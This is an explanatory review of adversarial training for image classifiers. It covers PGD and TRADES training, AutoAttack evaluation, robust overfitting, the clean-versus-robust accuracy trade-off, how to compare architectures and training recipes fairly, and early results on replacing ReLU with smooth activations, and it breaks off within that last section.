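# Robustness and accuracy across neural architectures and activation functions under adversarial training

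## What adversarial training does and why it costs accuracy

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. Researchers use it mainly to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that differ so little from ordinary ones that a person usually notices nothing, yet the network mislabels them. The defence partly works, but the network usually classifies fewer ordinary images correctly than it would after normal training. The size of both effects may depend on the network's architecture (the kind, number and arrangement of its layers) and on its activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input.

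The outcome is measured by clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder to classify and takes more computation.

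The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship. In the usual version, written ℓ∞, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel, but none by more than ε. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the budget is written as a fraction of that range, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The main alternative, ℓ2, limits the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the changes in a few pixels.

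### The objective and one training step

Normal training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is high if the network gives a low probability to the correct label y of an image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside the first:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

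The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a change δ within the budget. Training looks for weights that make this loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks, whereas a network with a value near zero on this objective would withstand any attack within the budget.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), and one training step on a batch of images runs as follows:

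1. For each image, draw a random starting change δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project: pull any value that has moved further than ε from the original back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken k steps.
5. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in normal training.

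Steps 2 and 3 together are

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε )

and an attack with k such steps is PGD-k. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used ten steps of the same size and gained nothing significant from more. Each attack step needs a pass forward and a pass back through the network, which makes a ten-step update about nine times as expensive as a normal one.

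Step 5 treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and the most common activation function has a kink. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found many different maxima with nearly the same loss, which is some evidence that the maxima PGD finds are close to the worst case.

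Their experiments also gave the first reason to think that the choice of network matters. Normal training only has to put a decision boundary between the images of different classes, while adversarial training also has to keep that boundary outside a small box around every image, which takes a more complicated boundary. Small networks that could learn an accurate classifier in normal training gave every image the same label after PGD training. A residual network with layers ten times wider reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

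### The TRADES loss

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but with a decision boundary so near that the attacker can push the image across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called these the natural error and the boundary error. The two add up to the robust error. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

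L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. This form of the loss is the common one, but Zhang and colleagues wrote 1/λ instead of β. The second term does not use the label y, so it penalises any change of prediction under attack, even a change away from a wrong answer. The penalty's gradient is zero at δ = 0, so the attack starts from a little random noise.

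The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness, so the same network can produce quite different results. With a ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% accuracy under PGD-20 at β = 0.1. These figures were 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by about 18 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only about 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5.

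### AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might have fooled the network on more images. PGD in particular can flatter a network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant alters none of its decisions, yet it can leave PGD with nothing to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

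- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far;
- APGD on a loss that does not react to rescaling of the scores (the difference of logits ratio), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients at all.

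An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models this way. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the TRADES model from 56.4% to 53.1%. Even for sound models, then, PGD and AutoAttack figures can differ by about three points.

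### Networks and activation functions

The training procedure does not depend on the type of network, according to the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Most of the experiments use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image; the output of each filter is a channel. A residual block passes its input through a few convolutions and adds the result back to the input, so the convolutions only have to supply a correction. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) introduced the wide residual network (WRN), which consists of one convolution, three groups of residual blocks, an averaging step and a final classifying layer. In the name WRN-d-k, d is the number of layers and k multiplies the basic number of channels. A WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

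A vision transformer uses no convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to the network as a sequence, much like the words in a language model's input. An operation called attention then mixes information between all the patches at once.

Without activation functions, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear map. Four functions recur in this literature:

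| Function | Formula | Behaviour near zero |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | slope rises smoothly |
| SiLU (or Swish) | x · sigmoid(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | smooth, dips slightly below zero for negative x |
| GELU | x · Φ(x), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution | smooth, with a similar dip |

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced the GELU activation function for normal training. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) brought smooth replacements for ReLU to adversarial training. ReLU's kink is a particular concern there because the attack and the weight update both follow gradients, so an abrupt change of slope can disturb the search for the perturbation δ as well as the learning.

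### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In normal deep learning it rarely hurts to train for longer. Test accuracy tends to creep up even after the network fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and plotted the error after every epoch (one pass through the training images), with cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% under PGD-10. From there it declined, and it ended at 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This is robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried (ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255, and 4/255 on ImageNet):

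| Dataset | Best robust accuracy (PGD) | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch instead of the last. Choosing that epoch on the test images would inflate the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues chose it on 1,000 images held out from the training set. With a small residual network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set. Gentler learning-rate schedules only smoothed the learning curve. Weight penalties and two popular forms of image augmentation, each tested without early stopping, all gave lower robust accuracy than the early-stopped network.

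This finding changed some rankings. With early stopping, the plain method of Mądry and colleagues reached 57.7% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the figure in the TRADES paper, which had come from an early checkpoint. Much of the apparent progress in training losses was therefore due to when training stopped, but not all of it. Gowal and colleagues later trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss, stopped both runs early and tested them with stronger attacks. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy against 50.8% for the plain method, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

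Making a network larger can improve its robustness, but it does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues progressively widened a WRN, robust accuracy at the best epoch kept improving, while the drop from the best epoch to the last stayed large at every width.

### Why clean accuracy falls

One explanation is that an attacker can reverse some of the features that make a classifier accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a small mathematical model. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal chance. It has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p (say 0.95) and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, with η small, around 3/√d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the average of all d has mean ηy and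 variance 1/d, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features, since the strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η barely affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, but can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features then drops from above 99% to below 1%.

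No cleverer classifier escapes. Take an attacked example with label +1 and strong feature +1. Its weak features now look like those of class −1. A clean example of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong looks the same, and the classifier must answer both alike, so it can be right about the attacked example only by being wrong about the clean one. Attacked examples of this kind make up a share p of the data, and their clean doubles a share 1 − p. The remaining cases give a smaller ratio. It follows that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

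δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. The best available compromise is to use only the strong feature, which gives 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to exactly this solution. The classifier loses more than four points of clean accuracy because it has to stop using the weak features.

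If real images were like this, a better architecture could at most bring a network up to the bound, and more data would not change the bound, since the argument assumes full knowledge of the distribution. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but normally trained networks overtook as the training set grew. This fits the model, though the experiments extend only to the size of existing datasets.

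Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real classes do not overlap in the way the model requires. They measured the ℓ∞ distance (the largest difference in any one colour value) between each image and its nearest neighbour from another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance within the training set was 0.212, or about 54/255. Two budgets of 8/255 total only 0.063, so the boxes around images of different classes never touch. The same held for MNIST, and for SVHN and a subset of ImageNet after they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

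They derived a classifier from this separation. It gives each new image the label of the class with the closest member, and it assumes that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. An image is then at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label does not change. The classifier therefore makes no errors on clean images or on images moved by less than r. The theorem does not apply to the toy model, whose classes overlap because its normal distributions have infinite tails.

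The proof is correct, but the distances between images in a dataset cannot rule out a trade-off in the distribution behind them. A finite sample from the toy model would pass the same test. With 1,000 weak features, η is about 0.095 and twice the budget is 0.38, while any two draws will almost certainly differ by several units in at least one feature. Yang and colleagues concede that their results do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Constructing their classifier also requires every possible image of each class, which no training set provides.

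Later evidence also weakens the claim. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a very robust network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. A budget of 8/255 is evidently enough to change what some images show, even if it never turns one image in the dataset into another. People therefore can't reach perfect robust accuracy at that budget either. But the best network in the paper reached only 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with roughly 90% for people, and that difference needs another explanation.

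Yang and colleagues looked for the reason for this accuracy loss in generalization, the step from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 83.5% of clean test images. Under PGD-10, it correctly classified about 93% of training images and 43.5% of test images, a robust generalization gap of about 50 points. The network had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on its training images. Some of the gap may be due to robust overfitting.

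Dropout switches off random units during training. Adding it to TRADES with β = 6 cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 43 to 26 points. Most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images, but robust test accuracy also rose, from 48.6% to 52.3%, with clean accuracy unchanged. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by less than two points and left robust accuracy about the same.

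On this account, much can still be changed. Yang and colleagues pointed out that researchers had designed new losses for robustness but kept network designs, optimisers and regularisation methods tuned for clean accuracy alone. They suggested architecture search as a way forward. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalization, but emphasises the amount of training data.

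## Comparing two networks fairly

Testing whether network A gains more from adversarial training than network B requires measuring how much the training raises each network's robust accuracy and how much it lowers its clean accuracy. A normally trained network has almost no robust accuracy, so the gain is practically the robust accuracy after adversarial training. Measuring the drop in clean accuracy requires training a second copy of each network normally.

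Many things besides architecture affect both numbers, often by more than the architecture does. The following procedure isolates the network:

1. Train A and B on the same images, including any extra or synthetic ones, with the same loss, attack steps, schedule and augmentation.
2. Match their size, either in parameters or in FLOPs (the arithmetic operations that one image requires), and state which.
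3. Tune weight decay for each network separately, with the same number of trials.
4. Choose the checkpoint (the saved weights to be tested) on validation images.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images.
6. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on the test set.
7. Repeat everything at several values of β or of the training budget ε, and compare the resulting curves.
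8. Train both networks normally on the same data, as a baseline for the lost clean accuracy.

### Weak attacks and gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give PGD too little information to guide its attack, as in Croce and Hein's rescaling example. Gowal and colleagues encountered it with MART, a training loss that treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones. A WRN-70-16 they trained with MART and extra images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

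Weak attacks overestimate some networks' robustness more than others', so they can change the ranking. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 in two ways, generating the training perturbations with either the cross-entropy loss or a margin loss (the best wrong class's score minus the right class's). The margin-loss version was more accurate under PGD-40 (54.7% versus 53.9%) but less accurate under stronger attacks (48.8% versus 50.8%).

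Evaluating with a weak attack can hide a loss of robustness. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested a method that stops the training attack early. In one setting, it raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 86.1% to 88.3%, while accuracy fell by only half a point under PGD-10 but by two points under the stronger AutoAttack.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) has more serious problems. It compares eleven activation functions by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each. Its headline result is 67.96% robust accuracy with ReLU, but this was measured against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of size ε. The researchers also added random noise to the attacked images before classifying them. The noise had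 a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25/255), three times the attacker's budget, and the attack did not account for it. With the learning-rate schedule unchanged, adding noise to both the training and the test images raised accuracy under FGSM from 47.1% to 56.0%.

Some of their other results show that the evaluation failed. A network with 78.7% clean accuracy had 81% and 83% accuracy under two further attacks. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy under a working attack, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. In a variant that spread the training over ten separate machines, accuracy was 77% under PGD but 51.5% under FGSM. PGD is essentially FGSM repeated in smaller steps, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. Their figures therefore can't be compared with AutoAttack results. Their ranking of the activation functions also changed with the learning-rate schedule.

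Noise at test time would also disqualify a network from the main public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) described in *RobustBench*. The leaderboard excludes networks that have random components, have zero gradients, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such designs usually make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. AutoAttack gives a warning when its result may be unreliable, and a fair test then needs an attack designed for that network.

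The budget must also match exactly. Some papers round 8/255, which is 0.0314, to 0.031. Pang and colleagues trained and tested a WRN-34-10 five times at each value, and its mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9% at 8/255 and 54.3% at 0.031.

### The training recipe

Papers that use the same architecture often train it differently. Pang and colleagues listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found batch sizes from 32 to 256, training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, and three different values of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, which discourages the network from fitting its training images too closely. Authors rarely discuss it, but in the experiments of Pang and colleagues it mattered more than doubling the width of the network:

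| Weight decay | WRN-34-10: clean | WRN-34-10: AutoAttack | WRN-34-20: clean | WRN-34-20: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 46.4% | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 49.0% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% | 87.0% | 53.3% |

Raising weight decay from the lowest to the highest value added almost six points of robust accuracy to each network, while doubling the width added about one point at most. If one paper had trained the narrow network with a weight decay of 0.0005 and another had trained the wide one with 0.0002, the narrow network would have seemed better by three points. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who tuned weight decay for clean accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

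With the TRADES loss, which network was more robust depended on weight decay. At a weight decay of 0.0002, the WRN-34-10 had 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the wider WRN-34-20 had 50.6%. At 0.0005, the wider network led by 54.4% to 53.8%. These were mostly single runs, and the later lead is small, but the wider network clearly gained more from the change. This is the reason to tune weight decay for each network instead of using the same value for both.

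Weight decay does not always matter this much. Gowal and colleagues varied it on a WRN-28-10 without extra data and found robust accuracy of 50.7% at 0.0001 and 50.8% at 0.0005. Robust accuracy fell substantially only with no weight decay (45.7%) or ten times as much (47.6%). The cause of the disagreement is unclear. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules, but when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate sooner, to avoid the earlier overfitting that low weight decay might have caused, 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. Both groups' results support 0.0005 as a starting point for wide residual networks, though not necessarily for other designs.

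The same problem arises with any setting that researchers have tuned on one family of networks. Gowal and colleagues noted that the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate in steps, had been tuned over the years to wide residual networks. Replacing it with a smooth cosine schedule lowered the robust accuracy of their WRN-28-10 from 50.8% to 47.5%, but the cosine schedule was slightly better for larger networks trained with extra data. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can matter as much. When Pang and colleagues replaced the usual stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, which is common for transformers, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 42.4%. They tried only one initial learning rate for AdamW, so better tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

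Training both networks with the same recipe can favour the one it was developed for. Using a separate recipe for each can hide the fact that one was tuned more than the other. The best compromise is to fix the data, loss and attack, and to give both networks the same number of tuning trials for everything else. Reporting results before and after tuning shows how much of the difference between the networks depends on tuning.

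*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared normal and adversarial training in two residual networks. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the study measured the distance to the decision boundary and how sharply it curved, using mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was closest. The type of training affected both measurements much more than architecture or test accuracy did. In both networks, adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. This seems to support the view that training matters more than architecture, but it can't show that the training recipe outweighs architecture among networks that have all had adversarial training. Switching from normal to adversarial training is a far larger change than using a different weight decay, and the study did not compare robust accuracy.

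### Matching size

Larger networks are usually more robust, so a new design that is also bigger may do better only because of its size. Gowal and colleagues gained about two percentage points of robust accuracy by going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-34-20, which has about five times as many parameters.

Networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. A DenseNet passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block, so it can reuse results and needs fewer weights. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, DenseNet-121 had about two-thirds as many parameters as ResNet-18, yet it reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack against 48.5%, and its clean accuracy was almost three points higher. It came within a point of the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. It would be a good choice when memory is limited,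 but Pang and colleagues warned that it may take longer to classify an image. A comparison at equal FLOPs or running time might turn out differently.

Claims that networks are similar in size also need checking. Pang and colleagues described the eleven networks in their architecture comparison as having comparable numbers of parameters, but the largest had almost fifteen times as many as the smallest.

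### Checkpoints and random variation

Robust overfitting makes the comparison depend on which checkpoints are tested. Two networks may peak at different epochs, so testing both after a fixed number of epochs can penalise the one that overfits sooner. Choosing each network's best epoch on the test set would instead favour the one whose accuracy fluctuates more.

Gowal and colleagues avoided this by measuring accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images throughout training and keeping the best checkpoint. With so few images, the standard error is about 1.6 points at 50% accuracy, which is tolerable for choosing an epoch but too large for comparing networks. The validation attack also has to be strong enough, since using a weak one may mean choosing the epoch at which the network masks its gradients most.

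Even with the same recipe and the same rule for choosing checkpoints, results differ from seed to seed. Five groups of repeated runs, including some from *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) and *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), give an idea of the spread, in points:

| Source | Network and data | Runs | Clean spread | Robust spread |
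|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 with extra images | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | – | 0.18 |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes | 5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

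Robust accuracy typically varies by 0.1 to 0.3 points between training runs, though the attacks used to measure it differ. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. Two identical networks, each trained once, would then differ by more than 0.55 points in about one of every twenty comparisons. With five runs of each network, the corresponding threshold for the difference between their means is roughly 0.25 to 0.3 points.

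Many published differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. In single runs by Pang and colleagues, a WRN-34-10 with Softplus scored 0.5 points higher under AutoAttack than one with ReLU. When they compared their TRADES networks with the best published CIFAR-10 models that used no extra data, neighbouring entries differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points. A gain of two or three points, however, is far too large to be due to the seed.

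The way researchers choose among runs also affects the comparison. For most settings, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one with the better validation accuracy, but their baseline figure summarises ten runs. If the spread is 0.23, the better of two runs is expected to beat the average by at most 0.13 points. This selection slightly favours every alternative over the baseline.

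The choice of test images also adds error. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. Testing two networks on the same images reduces the error in comparing them, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If exactly one network is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, and training with more seeds does not remove it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a finding by Jordan (2023) that seeds that do better on one test set do no better, on average, on another.

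These small spreads apply only to accuracy under attack. In the same 2026 paper, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds. Certified robustness counts an image only if a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

### Comparing curves

Suppose that network A has 85% clean and 51% robust accuracy, and network B has 83% and 53%. Either network may be better, because training A with a different β might match or surpass B's results. Zhang and colleagues shifted their ResNet-18's accuracies by more than the gap between A and B by changing only β.

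The remedy is to train each network at several values of β and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. One network is better if its curve lies above the other's throughout the range of interest. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user needs.

Plain adversarial training has no β, but varying its training budget can serve the same purpose, with the test budget fixed at 8/255. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison of losses, TRADES was more robust than the plain method but less accurate on clean images. When they raised the plain method's training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255, it reached 83.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy, practically matching TRADES on robust accuracy with slightly higher clean accuracy. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from being at a different point on a similar curve. An intermediate budget of 8.8/255 gave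 lower clean accuracy (82.1%) than either of the other two budgets, probably because clean accuracy varied so much between runs, so each point on such a curve needs several seeds.

### The cost relative to normal training

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust network without saying what the same network achieves after normal training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, tried to supply the missing figure for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The accuracy gap of a robust model m is

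Δ(m, r) = a_m − r

where a_m is the model's clean accuracy and r is the accuracy of a normally trained reference, so a negative gap is a loss. The reference may be the best normal classifier on record, a typical one, or a network with the same architecture. Only the last of these comes close to isolating the cost of adversarial training:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to best classifier | Mean gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
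|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The figures here come from the paper's tables because some of its captions contradict them. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but their mean in the tables is 87.5%.

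For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one as a proxy. For the WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the proxy is a WRN-40-8 with 95.3% accuracy. That is probably too low, since even the much smaller WRN-28-10 has a listed accuracy of 96.0%, so the comparison probably understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the proxies seem to err in the other direction. The most robust model, a WRN-70-16, has 75.1% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.2 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.3%. That matches the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to two decimal places, while the WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so a CIFAR-10 figure was apparently used in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The mean of 14.0 points from exact matches is therefore safer than 17.5, though it covers only ten models.

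Even exact matches don't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. The reference accuracies come from published papers and model collections that used their own training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional data. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose reference weights from older recipes where newer, improved ones existed, which makes the gap smaller. The averages give a fair idea of how much accuracy is usually lost, but they can't show which architecture loses least. That would require training each network with and without adversarial training on the same data.

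### Why leaderboard rank does not settle the question

RobustBench fixes the dataset, perturbation budget and attack, and its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model. This makes the robust accuracies comparable, but submitters choose the architecture, training recipe and training data. Croce and colleagues say the aim is to identify the most successful ideas in training robust models, but a successful entry usually combines several, so its robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much each one contributed.

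Ranking architectures by their reported accuracy can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the best WRN-34-20 of Pang and colleagues had 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger WRN-70-16 of Gowal and colleagues had 57.2%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-20 with nearly the same recipe as their larger network, and it reached 56.9%. The change of architecture therefore accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.8 points between the first two results. The rest comes from other differences, including a SiLU activation and averaging the weights over the course of training. Extra images have a still larger effect. With them and a few adjustments to the recipe, the same WRN-70-16 reached 65.9%.

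Leaderboards can hide the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On all four leaderboards in Bunzel's study, the ten most robust models had higher clean accuracy than the average entry. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, they averaged 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all entries. Better data, larger networks and better training recipes raise both accuracies at once, but increasing β for any one of these networks would normally still lower its clean accuracy.

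## Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function

The activation function is one of the easiest parts of a network to compare fairly, because replacing ReLU with another simple function keeps the number of layers, channels and weights the same and hardly changes the amount of computation. Several groups have tested whether smooth functions, which lack the jump in ReLU's slope at zero, make adversarial training more effective, and their results conflict.

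### An early test on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, adversarially trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. Half the images in each batch were attacked versions, made with a single gradient step towards the class that the network considered least likely. They then repeated the training with other activation functions. One was relu6, which is ReLU with its output capped at 6. Another was ReluDecay, relu(x) / (1 + β · relu(x)²), which falls back towards zero for large inputs. The only smooth one was the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of 4/255 at test time, the accuracies were:

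| Activation | Clean | One-step attack, as in training | Iterative attack towards the least likely class | Iterative attack away from the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5% | 75.1% | 8.0% | 23.2% |
| relu6 | 77.7% | 73.5% | 13.7% | 26.1% |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3% | 67.5% | 25.8% | 20.6% |
| tanh | 74.5% | 65.1% | 6.6% | 22.0% |

ReLU did best against the attack used in training. The ranking changed under the two iterative attacks, where ReluDecay did far better than ReLU against one and worse against the other. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that other activation functions could provide an extra defence against iterative attacks, but none of these networks withstood such attacks well, and each attack took only about five steps. Tanh was worse than ReLU in every column of the table, so a smooth activation function is not automatically better.

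### The case for smoothness

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues argued that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope changes abruptly at zero. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each unit by the slope of the activation function. For ReLU, that slope is one when the unit's input is positive and zero when it is negative. When an attack changes the pixels, some units' inputs cross zero and their slopes jump, so the gradient computed before the change may poorly predict how the network responds after it.

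Their first smooth substitute was Parametric Softplus:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), with slope 1 / (1 + e^(−αx))

The function gets closer to ReLU as α increases. With α = 10, the chosen value, a unit's slope rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as its input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, while ReLU's slope would go from 0 to 1. The smooth unit also lets some of the signal through when its input is slightly negative, so the attack can find changes that would switch the unit on.

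Poor gradients can weaken the attack, which makes the training images too easy, and can make the weight updates less effective.

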